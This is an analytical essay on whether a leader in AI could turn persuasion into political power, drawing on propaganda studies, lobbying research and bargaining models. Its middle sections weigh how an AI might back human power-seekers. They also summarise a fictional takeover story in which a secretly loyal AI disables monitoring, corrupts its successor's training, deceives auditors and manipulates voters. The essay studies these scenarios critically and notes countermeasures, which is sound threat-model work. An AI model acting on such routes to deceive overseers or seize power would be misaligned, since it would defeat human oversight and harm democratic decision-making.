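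The BBC's broadcasts to Italy did contribute to armed resistance after Germany occupied much of the country in 1943, when resistance groups fought the occupiers and their fascist allies. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) compared reception over time as well as between places. The BBC's signal reached Italy by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and sunspots changed how well this worked from month to month. Better reception led to markedly more resistance violence. But the researchers found that the BBC mainly helped existing groups coordinate, and had no lasting effect on the wider population's willingness to oppose the regime.

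The effects in these four studies differ in kind as well as size, so a persuasion rate doesn't suit all of them. It can describe Ukrainians who changed their vote because of Russian television, but it would make little sense for Italian partisans who already wanted to fight and learned from the radio when to do so, or for Croats who did the opposite of what a Serbian broadcaster might have wanted.

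### What an AI leader could and could not reproduce

Control of the media seems to matter a lot. Hitler's speeches won few votes while his opponents controlled radio, and five weeks of Nazi broadcasting reversed radio's effect on the Nazi vote. But the Nazis got control of radio by entering government. Rwanda's RTLM had powerful backers from the start, but it became the voice of the state only after its allies seized power. In both countries, propaganda worked best for people who already had the political influence that a leader in AI would be seeking.

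A foreign AI leader could approach a media monopoly if most people in another country relied on its assistant for news. That country's government could still block the service, as Ukraine blocked Russian channels on cable. Users would also have local newspapers, broadcasters and perhaps rival assistants. Russian television changed votes without a monopoly, but mainly among people who were already sympathetic.

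Existing sympathy with the message is the most consistent condition for persuasion across the studies. It appears in German cities with a history of pogroms, in districts that voted for antisemitic parties before 1914 and among pro-Russian Ukrainians. A leader in AI could not quickly create such a history, but it could exploit one better than a radio station. A station sends the same programme to everyone, so it attracts some listeners and repels others. An AI could work out each person's views from conversation, make its case to those who seem receptive and leave the rest alone.

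This might prevent much of the backfire seen in Germany and Ukraine. It would probably not make each argument much stronger, because personal details have added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments. The leader also could not count on keeping the conversations private. If a user whom the assistant had left alone saw what it was telling a neighbour, the backfire would return.

Long exposure appears to matter more for how long beliefs last than for how quickly votes change. Radio moved votes in five weeks in 1933, and Hitler's speeches had their one clear success in a six-day campaign. The beliefs that survived for half a century came from up to twelve years of schooling and propaganda during childhood. Better AI can't shorten childhood, and a capability lead of a few months would last less than one school year. AI tutors might one day give a foreign company a role in children's education,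 but a national ministry would normally choose the curriculum and could change the supplier.

Popularity alone would not be enough for political influence either. An AI leader might attract millions of foreign users because its assistant is useful and entertaining, as West German television was. If the assistant mainly made their lives easier and more pleasant, they might become more content with a government the leader wanted to weaken.

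Force and organisation are the hardest conditions for a foreign AI leader to supply. RTLM could promise that killers would go unpunished because its allies ran the army and police, and militias carried its message into villages its broadcasts did not reach. The BBC did not control the police in occupied Italy, but partisans there were already fighting. An AI leader could give similar groups better plans, translations and messages within days, but it could not create an armed movement with words alone where few people were willing to fight.

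A foreign ruler who already controls the police, schools and broadcasters could rent AI from the leader in AI and use it alongside all three. The ruler might then gain far more political influence from the AI than any outsider could. The AI's owner would gain only what it could extract in return, which would depend on how badly the ruler needed to keep the service.

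## Persuading the few people who decide

Propaganda has worked best for people who already governed, so a leader in AI might try to persuade those who govern instead of the public. A few hundred legislators, ministers, officials and company heads make most of the decisions it would care about. A campaign may have to text 20 million voters to get a few hundred thousand replies, but an AI leader with only a few hundred targets could spend months studying each one.

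Small gains with each person can also add up. Suppose nine committee members are each equally likely to vote for or against a bill and decide independently. The bill passes half the time. If better arguments raise each member's chance of voting yes to 60 percent, it passes 73 percent of the time. Real committee members mostly follow their parties, which leaves fewer people to persuade but makes the waverers matter more. A waverer's agreement can matter a great deal and still not last. In 2025 the US Senate was considering a moratorium on state regulation of AI. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, recounts that Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a deal on it with Senator Ted Cruz. Less than 24 hours later she had backed out and the moratorium was dead.

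That reversal suggests why officials may be harder to persuade than voters. They have staff who check claims, rivals who attack concessions, their own interests to protect, and years of experience dealing with people who want something from them.

### What changes an official's mind

Some of the best evidence comes from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples, so they weren't just accepting whatever a researcher told them. But they did not distinguish between studies in rich and poor countries.

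The other experiment measured what municipalities did. Researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention, where a presenter explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes are cheap and work well, and attendees received a printed summary. Hjort and colleagues report that learning about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Columbia Business School describes this as a 33 percent increase, measured 15 to 24 months later. Together, these figures imply that adoption rose from about 30 percent to about 40 percent. The persuasion rate is therefore roughly 0.10/(1 − 0.30), or 14 percent, close to the estimate for Fox News and its viewers.

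That is a large effect for one meeting, but the mayors had little reason to refuse, since reminder letters bring in money and few people object to them. A foreign company asking for a treaty or a weaker safety law would meet more resistance.

Legislators also respond to information about what their own voters think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

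An AI leader could produce such polls cheaply, but an honest poll pushes a legislator towards the district's opinion, whatever it is. To push towards its own position, the leader would have to release only the polls that suited it. Officials already receive plenty of selective evidence. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), a commentary on the Brazilian study, raises concerns about "information overload" as many interested parties press such evidence on local politicians. One more source of well-written evidence might not stand out, especially if every other lobby has AI too.

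Both experiments used people or printed results, not AI, to persuade officials. They show that officials will act on useful information, but they don't measure how much better an AI would be at supplying it.

### Access, and help for allies

An argument can persuade only people who hear it. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation chose at random whether to mention this. When it mentioned the donations, senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often. The people and the subject were the same in both cases, so a better argument would not have removed the difference.

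Lobbyists' pay provides similar evidence. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied whether American lobbyists sell knowledge of a subject or connections to politicians, and found some of both. When politicians moved to new committees, lobbyists with ties to them tended to follow them to the new subject, which a subject expert would be unlikely to do. Some experts did get a hearing from both parties, but clients paid a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. AI can supply expertise immediately, but connections take years to build unless the leader hires lobbyists who already have them.

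Much lobbying may be help for allies rather than persuasion. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) set out to explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. They argue that a legislator cares about many issues but has too few staff to work on them all, so a lobbyist who provides research, political intelligence and draft text lets an ally do more on the issue they share. This help doesn't change the ally's mind, but it can lead them to write an amendment they would otherwise have left for next year.

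Helping sympathetic legislators with research and drafting is probably the most promising form of lobbying for an AI leader, because AI does both well and in bulk. The leader could give a legislator something like a full policy department within a week. This would count as political influence if a bill passed that would otherwise have failed for lack of attention. The leader would still need existing allies, and its opponents' allies could get much the same help from any good commercial model. Its advantage would depend on how much better its private model was than those models at finding votes or drafting a text that survives scrutiny.

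### Is there a ceiling on political skill?

A game has a low skill ceiling if the best possible player is hardly better than a competent one. In noughts and crosses, for example, any two careful players will draw. Chess has a far higher ceiling, so a much stronger player wins nearly every time. People who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible tend to think politics is more like noughts and crosses.

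They argue that skill has a high ceiling mostly where rules are clear, results are measurable and luck plays little part. Politics is noisy, and the people in it adapt and resist. Famous politicians have usually risen to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and few have clearly repeated the feat in very different conditions. Sales seems similar. Beyond a fairly modest level of skill, the salespeople who do best are mainly those who find the right customers and make many attempts.

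People who think persuasion has a high ceiling often concede that mass persuasion is limited, because one speech has to suit everybody, but they don't concede this for individuals. An AI could read everything a minister has published and make a different case to each member of the cabinet. If a politician spent 15 minutes alone with you, bringing up one thing after another that you already believe is true and important, you might well vote for them. People's preferences are also inconsistent, which a skilled persuader can exploit. Defenders of a high ceiling cite Lyndon Johnson, famous for his command of the US Senate in the 1950s, as an example of extraordinary talent.

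Johnson is a mixed example. As Senate majority leader he could offer committee seats and help with bills, so part of his success came from trading favours. As president he lost so much support over Vietnam that he decided not to seek another term in 1968. His gifts were real but worked much better in the Senate than in the presidency, roughly as the sceptics would predict.

The evidence on tailoring is also mixed. In experiments with ordinary people, giving an AI a few personal facts barely made it more persuasive, but a minister's speeches and voting record contain far more information than a survey does. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested simulating the target and trying arguments on the simulation until one works. That might help, but the simulation could be wrong, and the only way to check it is against the real minister. A minister decides on a particular treaty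 once and may never reveal what settled it, whereas a chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result.

Another reader thought superhuman mathematics would come long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution shaped human minds to persuade each other but not to do mathematics. AI has since beaten champion debaters in text, so it is possible to persuade better than human experts do in that format. Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and writing faster, which may matter less with a minister whose staff can already produce long, factual briefings.

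Even a low ceiling on persuasive ability would allow some influence. Where chance heavily affects outcomes, a slightly better persuader often loses but still wins more than its rivals over many attempts. This advantage is more useful to an AI leader who wants small concessions from many officials than to one who needs a particular president to sign a particular order this month.

### Backing many human proxies

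*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* tries to avoid the ceiling. It argues that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over nations, so an AI could do it by helping a human proxy. The post was written in reply to a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power", meaning that people notice attempts to gain power and push back. Because luck plays a part, it recommends that the AI back many ambitious people and put more effort into those who make progress.

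The post argues that dictators were not merely lucky, since most had an unusually open desire for power, and Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. This argument suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the winners. Suppose 1,000 people in a country seriously plan to seize power and one succeeds. If all of them were extraordinarily ambitious, ambition cannot explain why that one succeeded. Learning how much skill mattered would require comparing skilled plotters with clumsy ones, including those historians never noticed. The post acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, and presents the portfolio as the remedy.

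Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI backs one plotter in each of 50 countries. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 percent. If the AI's help raises each plotter's chance to 1 in 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. The result depends mostly on whether the AI can improve each plotter's chances tenfold, which is disputed.

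The AI also can't choose which of the 50 countries it gets. An AI seeking any foothold might be content with a small state, but a leader in AI that needs a decision from Washington or Beijing would not be. Backing 50 rivals for the same office in one country doesn't solve this, because helping one would hurt the others. The winner might also stop cooperating, since a ruler with an army needs a political adviser less than a candidate does.

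A campaign network's success rate can overstate its influence on elections, because backing a favourite may earn some gratitude but doesn't change who wins. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign network, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in the 2026 US elections. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

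Time is another difficulty. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and the post replies that an AI could also spend years failing. That may be true if nobody switches the AI off, but a leader whose capability lead lasts months cannot wait for a war. The post expects AI itself to cause crises, for instance through mass unemployment. That would shorten the wait, but the leader still could not control when a crisis came.

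### How an AI company's chief might take power

The most detailed account of influence over decision-makers is a fictional one, Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. It follows the head of a company called OpenBrain, who starts with far more power than an ordinary plotter. Kastner calls it one plausible story among several. The table lists what has to be true at each step.

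| Time | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | The chief asks an AI how to make the company's models secretly loyal to him | He wants power, and has an unmonitored AI that never refuses |
| August 2027 | He gets extra permissions from compliant staff and turns off monitoring, and the AI corrupts its successor's training | Developers can reliably give an AI a goal, but nobody can detect which goal it has |
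| Rest of 2027 | The president creates an oversight committee, and the AI talks its ambitious members out of seizing more control | The AI is superhumanly persuasive, and the committee trusts the system it oversees |
| Early 2028 | The president hands rival projects' computers to OpenBrain, and the AI fools the rivals' auditors | A lead of three to six months holds, and fear of China outweighs the rivals' suspicions |
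| Late 2028 | The AI writes the chief's speeches, tilts social media in his favour and undermines his opponents. An ally wins the presidency | The AI runs most feeds, its favouritism stays hidden, and voters respond to it |
| Afterwards | The chief replaces presidential advisers with his own people and makes the real decisions | No president, court or Congress pushes back successfully |

Persuasion matters in dealing with the committee, the president and the voters, but most of it is possible because the AI is secretly loyal to the chief. Officials keep consulting an AI that works for someone else, and it can deceive the people who test it. Without that loyalty, the AI might still talk committee members out of seizing more power, but it wouldn't do so for the chief's benefit. Kastner admits some tension in assuming that developers can give AI the goals they intend but can't tell what goals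 it has.

The late 2028 step looks weak given evidence from real elections, where campaigns seldom move many votes between well-known candidates. Slightly influencing millions of users, even with control of the feeds, is a different skill from getting one official to take a specific action.

In a comment on the story, Kastner suggested that the AI might succeed without being superhuman at politics, by matching the best human politicians, knowing what everyone involved wants and influencing all of them in a coordinated way. Kastner also stressed that the chief starts with power and prestige, and might have risen anyway with luck and political skill. That makes the story more believable, but it also means that less of the chief's rise is due to the AI.

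A reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation could multiply the CEO's odds of becoming a dictator by more than ten. To reach a 10 percent chance that way, the CEO would need to start with about a 1.1 percent chance, which is very high for becoming a dictator. Kastner's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of a CEO using AI to become a dictator at 2 to 20 percent, if AI itself does not take over. These estimates are guesses and cover every method, not just persuasion.

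Several of the steps would be fairly easy to block. Kastner thinks a government that was worried enough could prevent secret loyalties by monitoring everyone at AI companies, including the chief, and banning internal models that never refuse requests. Forethought recommends sharing the best models with several independent groups, which would let a committee that doubted its AI consult another of similar ability. The chief also has a selfish reason to hesitate, because he can't verify that the AI is loyal to him. An AI that was only using him would behave like a loyal one until the end.

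### The AI companies' record in Washington

AI companies have so far relied on ordinary lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta, whose models are not the strongest, spent $5.9 million by itself (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). If the companies with the best AI had found a cheaper substitute for lobbyists, they would probably not be spending more on them.

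They spent much more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and similar groups. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if it acts independently of the candidate. One recipient, Leading the Future, whose funders include two prominent venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Another, Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards.

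Leading the Future did badly, and its victories came almost entirely in safe seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) describes this as the only competitive race the group entered, while *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts three and says it lost them all.

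In its most expensive success, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a Democratic primary in New York. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but, as Stan notes, the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may therefore have gained little from the win, because it probably still got a critic in Congress.

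Public First's better results don't show that it was better at persuasion. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Another group opposed mostly Republicans, and every candidate it targeted lost. Gage warns that the effect of that group's money is hard to separate from the effect of the national swing toward Democrats. The same caution applies to Leading the Future's defeats, since all three of its losing candidates were Republicans.

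Campaign money can influence legislators without deciding any election, if they fear it will be used against them. The midterms may have hurt the industry most by reducing that fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups and thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Even before the vote, Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reported that some of the industry's richest figures were holding back money because it might hurt the candidates it was meant to help.

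Imitating public support has not been a clear substitute either. Build American AI, an industry group, advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters, but Transformer found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on ads to gather them. Such a list is cheap to assemble, at about a dollar a name, and legislators can find that out. They learn much less from it than from a survey of their own district.

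The companies seem to have done better with the executive branch, where fewer people decide. Campaign Legal Center argues that money the industry directed at Donald Trump's incoming administration from late 2024 produced clear policy "returns". The centre campaigns against money in politics, and Trump may have favoured some of those policies anyway. Personal access has sometimes mattered too, even without superhuman persuasion. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that Trump cited a call with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, as part of the reason he did not send the National Guard to San Francisco.

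The known efforts consisted of donations, advertisements and human lobbyists, so they don't test what a far better AI could do if it spoke to officials directly. They do show that having some of the world's best AI has not yet given a company reliable control over its own government's decisions, since Anthropic was suing the Pentagon in March 2026.

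## Skill, power and resolve in bargaining between states

A foreign government bargaining over territory, trade or weapons can reject any offer. Both sides then face the consequences of having no deal, which may be a stand-off or a war. How bad those consequences would be for each side limits what even a superb negotiator can win.

### The bargaining range

The standard analysis, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), examines why wars happen when both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by settling beforehand.

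Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a territory, and A would win all of it in a war with probability p. War would cost the two sides cA and cB, counted as shares of the territory's value. A expects p − cA from fighting, so it accepts any share above that. B expects 1 − p − cB, so it accepts any share for A below p + cB. These limits are the two sides' reservation values, the worst deals they would take rather than fight. The deals between them form the bargaining range.

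If A's probability of winning is p = 0.7 and war costs each side 0.1, A expects 0.6 from a war and B expects 0.2. Both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to fighting. The range is 0.2 wide because that is the combined cost of the war.

Resolve, a side's willingness to suffer losses rather than concede, enters Fearon's model through cA and cB, the two sides' costs of war. Fearon measures these costs relative to what each side stands to gain, so a government that cares intensely about the territory has a lower cost than one that cares less, even if both would lose the same number of soldiers.

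The result assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling and that the two sides can divide whatever they are disputing. Fearon thinks they usually can, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Sometimes domestic politics or custom hinders such deals. For example, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne before the Franco-Prussian War could in principle have taken turns, but probably nobody suggested it.

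### What skill can win inside the range

The range shows which deals are possible, but not which one the two sides will choose. For that, economists often use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. The asymmetric version, which the textbook chapter *Bargaining Theory* sets out, gives A a bargaining power α between 0 and 1 and gives B the rest. In the example, it selects the share x that maximises

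(x − 0.6)^α × (0.8 − x)^(1 − α)

The first bracket is A's gain compared with war, and the second is B's. At the maximum, α/(x − 0.6) = (1 − α)/(0.8 − x), which gives

x = 0.6 + 0.2α

Suppose α measures A's bargaining skill relative to B's. If the negotiators were evenly matched (α = 0.5), A would get 0.7 of the territory. If much better AI raised α to 0.9, A would get 0.78. The table compares this gain of 0.08 with the effects of other changes A might make.

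| Change, from p = 0.7, both costs 0.1 and α = 0.5 | Bargaining range | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A bargains far better (α = 0.9) | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A has more resolve (cA = 0.02) | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.74 |
| War becomes costlier for B (cB = 0.3) | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A becomes stronger (p = 0.9) | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.90 |

A perfect negotiator with a 70 percent chance of winning a war gets the same share, 0.8, as a hopeless one with a 90 percent chance. This is a serious problem for the idea that a state leading in AI could use diplomacy in place of weapons it has not yet built.

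The difficulty is smaller when both sides would lose a lot from a breakdown. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 always gains A 0.4 times the width of the range. If war cost each side 0.3 instead of 0.1, the range would run from 0.4 to 1.0 and the same improvement in skill would gain A 0.24. Better negotiating should therefore help an AI leader most in disputes that both sides badly want to settle, and least where one side could walk away and lose almost nothing.

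### Patience as bargaining power

Some of what looks like skill may be patience. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize, which loses value to each of them with every round of delay. Let δA and δB be the fractions of its value that the prize keeps for each player after one round. If A makes the first offer, it gets

(1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB)

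If the prize keeps 90 percent of its value each round for both players, A gets 53 percent. If it keeps 95 percent for A and 90 percent for B, A gets 69 percent. A's patience helps because B would have to offer A a lot in the next round, so B has little to gain by refusing now. Both players can work out how the haggling would go, so they agree on the first offer without any persuasion or deception.

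Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible. With very short rounds, α depends on how quickly each side loses value by waiting. If B loses value twice as fast as A, α is two-thirds, and A would get about 0.73 of the territory in the example.

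An AI leader might be either the patient or the impatient side in a negotiation. If it expects its new factories to make it much stronger, it can wait while the rival grows anxious. If it expects rivals to catch up within nine months, it needs a deal before then, and a rival that knows this can stall. A short capability lead could therefore weaken the leader's bargaining position even while its AI is the better negotiator.

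### Could skill move the range?

The worked example holds the range fixed, but a far better negotiator might get around that limit. It could learn the other side's reservation value, change the other side's beliefs about a war, bring in other issues, recruit allies or make promises the other side can trust.

Knowing B's reservation value would let A take nearly everything in the range. In Fearon's model, if A can make a final demand and knows how much B will tolerate, it demands just up to that limit, which is 0.8 in the example. If A doesn't know the limit, it has to weigh a larger share against a greater risk of war. Suppose B's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.25, so that B's limit is 0.8 or 0.95. B would accept a demand of 0.8 in either case, but a demand of 0.95 would lead to war half the time, giving A an average of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775. A therefore demands 0.8.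 If A knew B's limit, it would average 0.875, so the knowledge is worth 0.075, about as much as the earlier gain in skill.

Better AI may help state A most in working out what state B would accept, because A can use that knowledge without convincing anybody. But B has reason to exaggerate its resolve, so A would learn little from B's statements and would have to rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as budgets and troop movements. A would also find nothing if B's cabinet had not yet decided what it would accept.

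Changing B's beliefs is harder. A wants B to think that A is stronger or more determined than it is, and B knows this. Fearon models a case in which B announces what it would fight for before A makes its demand. If B can bluff without penalty, it will say whatever produces the smallest demand, so A ignores the announcement and makes the same demand it would have made anyway. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Cheap talk can help in some other kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that a party is serious about negotiating, but here it leaves the risk of war unchanged.

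Even true warnings can fail for this reason. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had already discounted such statements. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Japan had a related problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan might have got a peaceful compromise if Russia had known what Japan knew. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI leader with a powerful secret model could face the same problem,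 since a demonstration convincing enough to frighten a rival might also show the rival how to defend itself.

A reputation for superhuman persuasion could make matters worse, because a government that can't tell the leader's honest warnings from its bluffs may ignore both. The model assumes that B reasons well, but real governments sometimes don't. AI might also help where B can check a claim for itself, for example by pointing out a flaw in B's war plan. But according to *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace where the two sides have different private information about the balance of power, so an AI could not invent one that does.

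States make threats believable by doing things that a less determined state would avoid. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be politically damaging to break. An AI leader could make public commitments and sign alliances straight away, but building new weapons would take time.

Adding other issues to the negotiation is a more promising use of intelligence, because it can make both sides better off. If B cares most about fishing rights and A about a naval base, a package covering both may satisfy each side where separate talks would fail. An AI could search through thousands of such packages. B would still have an incentive to misstate what it values to get larger concessions in return for giving it up. B could also use its own AI to check A's package before signing.

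Allies can increase A's strength itself. If a third state's support raised p from 0.7 to 0.9, both ends of the range would rise by 0.2, though the ally would want something in return. Recruiting allies is the use of words that comes closest to replacing weapons. It works only if the third state believes the leader's promises, and a state that is quickly growing stronger has trouble making credible ones.

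Fearon's explanation of preventive war shows why. Suppose a disputed territory yields 1 unit a year and both sides discount each future year by a further 10 percent, so the whole stream of income is worth 10 units today. A war would cost B 1 unit. B has a 50 percent chance of winning now but only 20 percent from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to B. If B waits, A can give it at most the full 1 unit this year. From next year A will be strong enough to demand 90 percent of the income, leaving B with 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 units, so B attacks.

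A would promise to be generous later, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. In the model, B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not an attack by A. An AI leader would have this problem throughout the buildout lag, when rivals could see the factories going up. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. For an AI leader, that might mean sharing its models or chips, which would reassure rivals because it reduced the lead.

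### Talleyrand at Vienna

Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand is the best-known example of a diplomat who made up for his country's weakness. He represented defeated France at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, where the victors had intended to decide the main questions among themselves. Russia and Prussia then fell out with Austria and Britain over Poland and Saxony. Talleyrand offered French support to Austria and Britain, and in January 1815 the three countries signed a secret defensive alliance, though they had been at war with France less than a year earlier. Prussia, which had wanted all of Saxony, accepted part of it.

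Talleyrand used a quarrel he had not started, and he had something to offer because France was still a great power whose army could tip the balance. It also helped that, as Fearon observes, rulers in that period could divide and trade territory more easily than governments could after the First World War, when nationalism made this politically difficult. France's improved position didn't last, because Napoleon returned to power in March 1815 and, after his defeat at Waterloo, the allies imposed harsher terms on France than they had in 1814.

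### How Iceland beat Britain

The Cod Wars, in which Iceland repeatedly extended its fishing limits and Britain sent ships to protect its trawlers, are a clearer test of how much an individual diplomat matters. Although Iceland had only a few gunboats against the Royal Navy, it "essentially won four disputes", according to Steinsson (2016), who includes a dispute over an earlier British ban on landing Icelandic fish.

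*Did he matter?* (Jóhannesson, 2003) examines Andrew Gilchrist, Britain's ambassador to Iceland when the first Cod War began in 1958. Gilchrist was energetic and combative. On the night after the first clashes at sea, he invited foreign journalists to dinner, hoping they would see an ugly riot outside his residence. When the crowd was too timid, he played bagpipe music at it on his gramophone until people broke his windows. Icelandic critics later blamed him for misleading London.

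Jóhannesson concludes that the first Cod War would have gone much the same way with "Micky Mouse or Machiavelli" as British ambassador instead of Gilchrist. He compares it with the two wars that followed in the 1970s, under other ambassadors. One of them was modest and quiet, and another was an extremely able diplomat who had to leave in February 1976 when Iceland broke off relations. Britain conceded in all three wars. In 1961 it accepted a 12-mile limit in return for three years of restricted fishing inside it. After the third war it accepted a 200-mile limit and got only limited and temporary fishing rights, according to CIMSEC's *The Cod Wars and Today*.

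Gilchrist understood Iceland's reservation value fairly well, and warned in 1958 that on fishing limits no Icelander was Britain's friend. Before the war began, he proposed a compromise very similar to the one Britain accepted in 1961. The British government paid little attention, partly because the trawling industry was a powerful lobby and partly because officials worried about setting a precedent. The Foreign Office even asked him to send fewer and shorter telegrams. Much better analysis from an AI would not have helped Britain if ministers had treated it the same way.

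The bargaining range helps explain why Iceland won. Iceland had great resolve because it depended on fish for its exports. It also hosted an American base at Keflavík that NATO needed for tracking Soviet submarines, and Britain and its allies could have lost that base in a wider fight. Suppose Iceland had a 10 percent chance of winning an all-out struggle, but Britain's losses from the struggle would have equaled 80 percent of the value of the fishing grounds. Britain would then have accepted any Icelandic share up to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9.

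Outside powers also gave Iceland alternatives. When Britain banned landings of its fish, the Soviet Union signed a large oil-for-fish agreement and the United States bought unsold fish. Good Authority reports that the United States later pressed Britain privately to give way, and that neither side believed the other's threats before each conflict began. Icelandic leaders threatened to leave NATO and close the base only when public anger at home left them little choice. That anger probably made the threats more believable than any diplomat could have.

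The comparison is mostly evidence about ambassadors, who carried messages and seldom made decisions. Jóhannesson accepts that the British prime minister and Icelandic politicians mattered more. An actor with an AI lead could use its AI to help top decision-makers, and such help might have changed Britain's poor decision to send warships. Even so, an excellent British strategy would probably have been to concede sooner and with smaller losses.

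In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, a general account of how weak states bargain with strong ones, Habeeb argues that military strength is a misleading measure of power in negotiations. How much a state can achieve depends on how committed it is to a settlement, how far it can control the outcome alone, and how good its alternatives are. Iceland, for example, could declare a new fishing limit without anyone's consent, and Britain then had to choose between using force and accepting the limit.

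A similar imbalance existed between the United States and Panama. Habeeb and Zartman, in *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, follow the talks from the riots in the Canal Zone in January 1964 to the new treaty of 1977. Panama could never have taken the canal by force, but it won a treaty under which the United States would hand it over at the end of 1999. However, the negotiations took 13 years, far longer than a leader in AI could count on staying ahead.

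These cases are well known partly because the result was surprising, so they can't show how often weak states succeed. An article in Tufts Magazine about research on small countries negotiating with large ones reports only that some did surprisingly well. It mentions strong relationships, original ideas and a reputation for honesty as sources of negotiating power, but AI could quickly supply only the ideas.

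### How much do negotiators differ?

Historians can't observe how the Congress of Vienna would have gone with a different French negotiator, but psychologists can have many people negotiate the same deal. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a study by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues in which nearly 150 business students formed groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, using a different simulation each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 percent of the variation in their scores.

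This is good evidence that some people negotiate better than others, but not that skill determines 46 percent of what a negotiator gets. In a typical car-purchase exercise, the instructions set the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. Skill can only affect where the price falls between those limits. If the seller needs $9,000 and the buyer will pay up to $10,000, skill could explain all the variation in price without ever changing the price by more than $1,000. Such experiments measure something like α, but in disputes between states much of the result depends on what sets the range.

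In a later study, *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) found that the particular pairing of negotiators explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. People who negotiate together twice remember the first time, so the study used twins as stand-ins for each other. While one twin bargained with a series of partners, the other bargained elsewhere with those partners' twins. If the finding about pairings also holds for governments, an AI that does well against one of them may do much less well against another.

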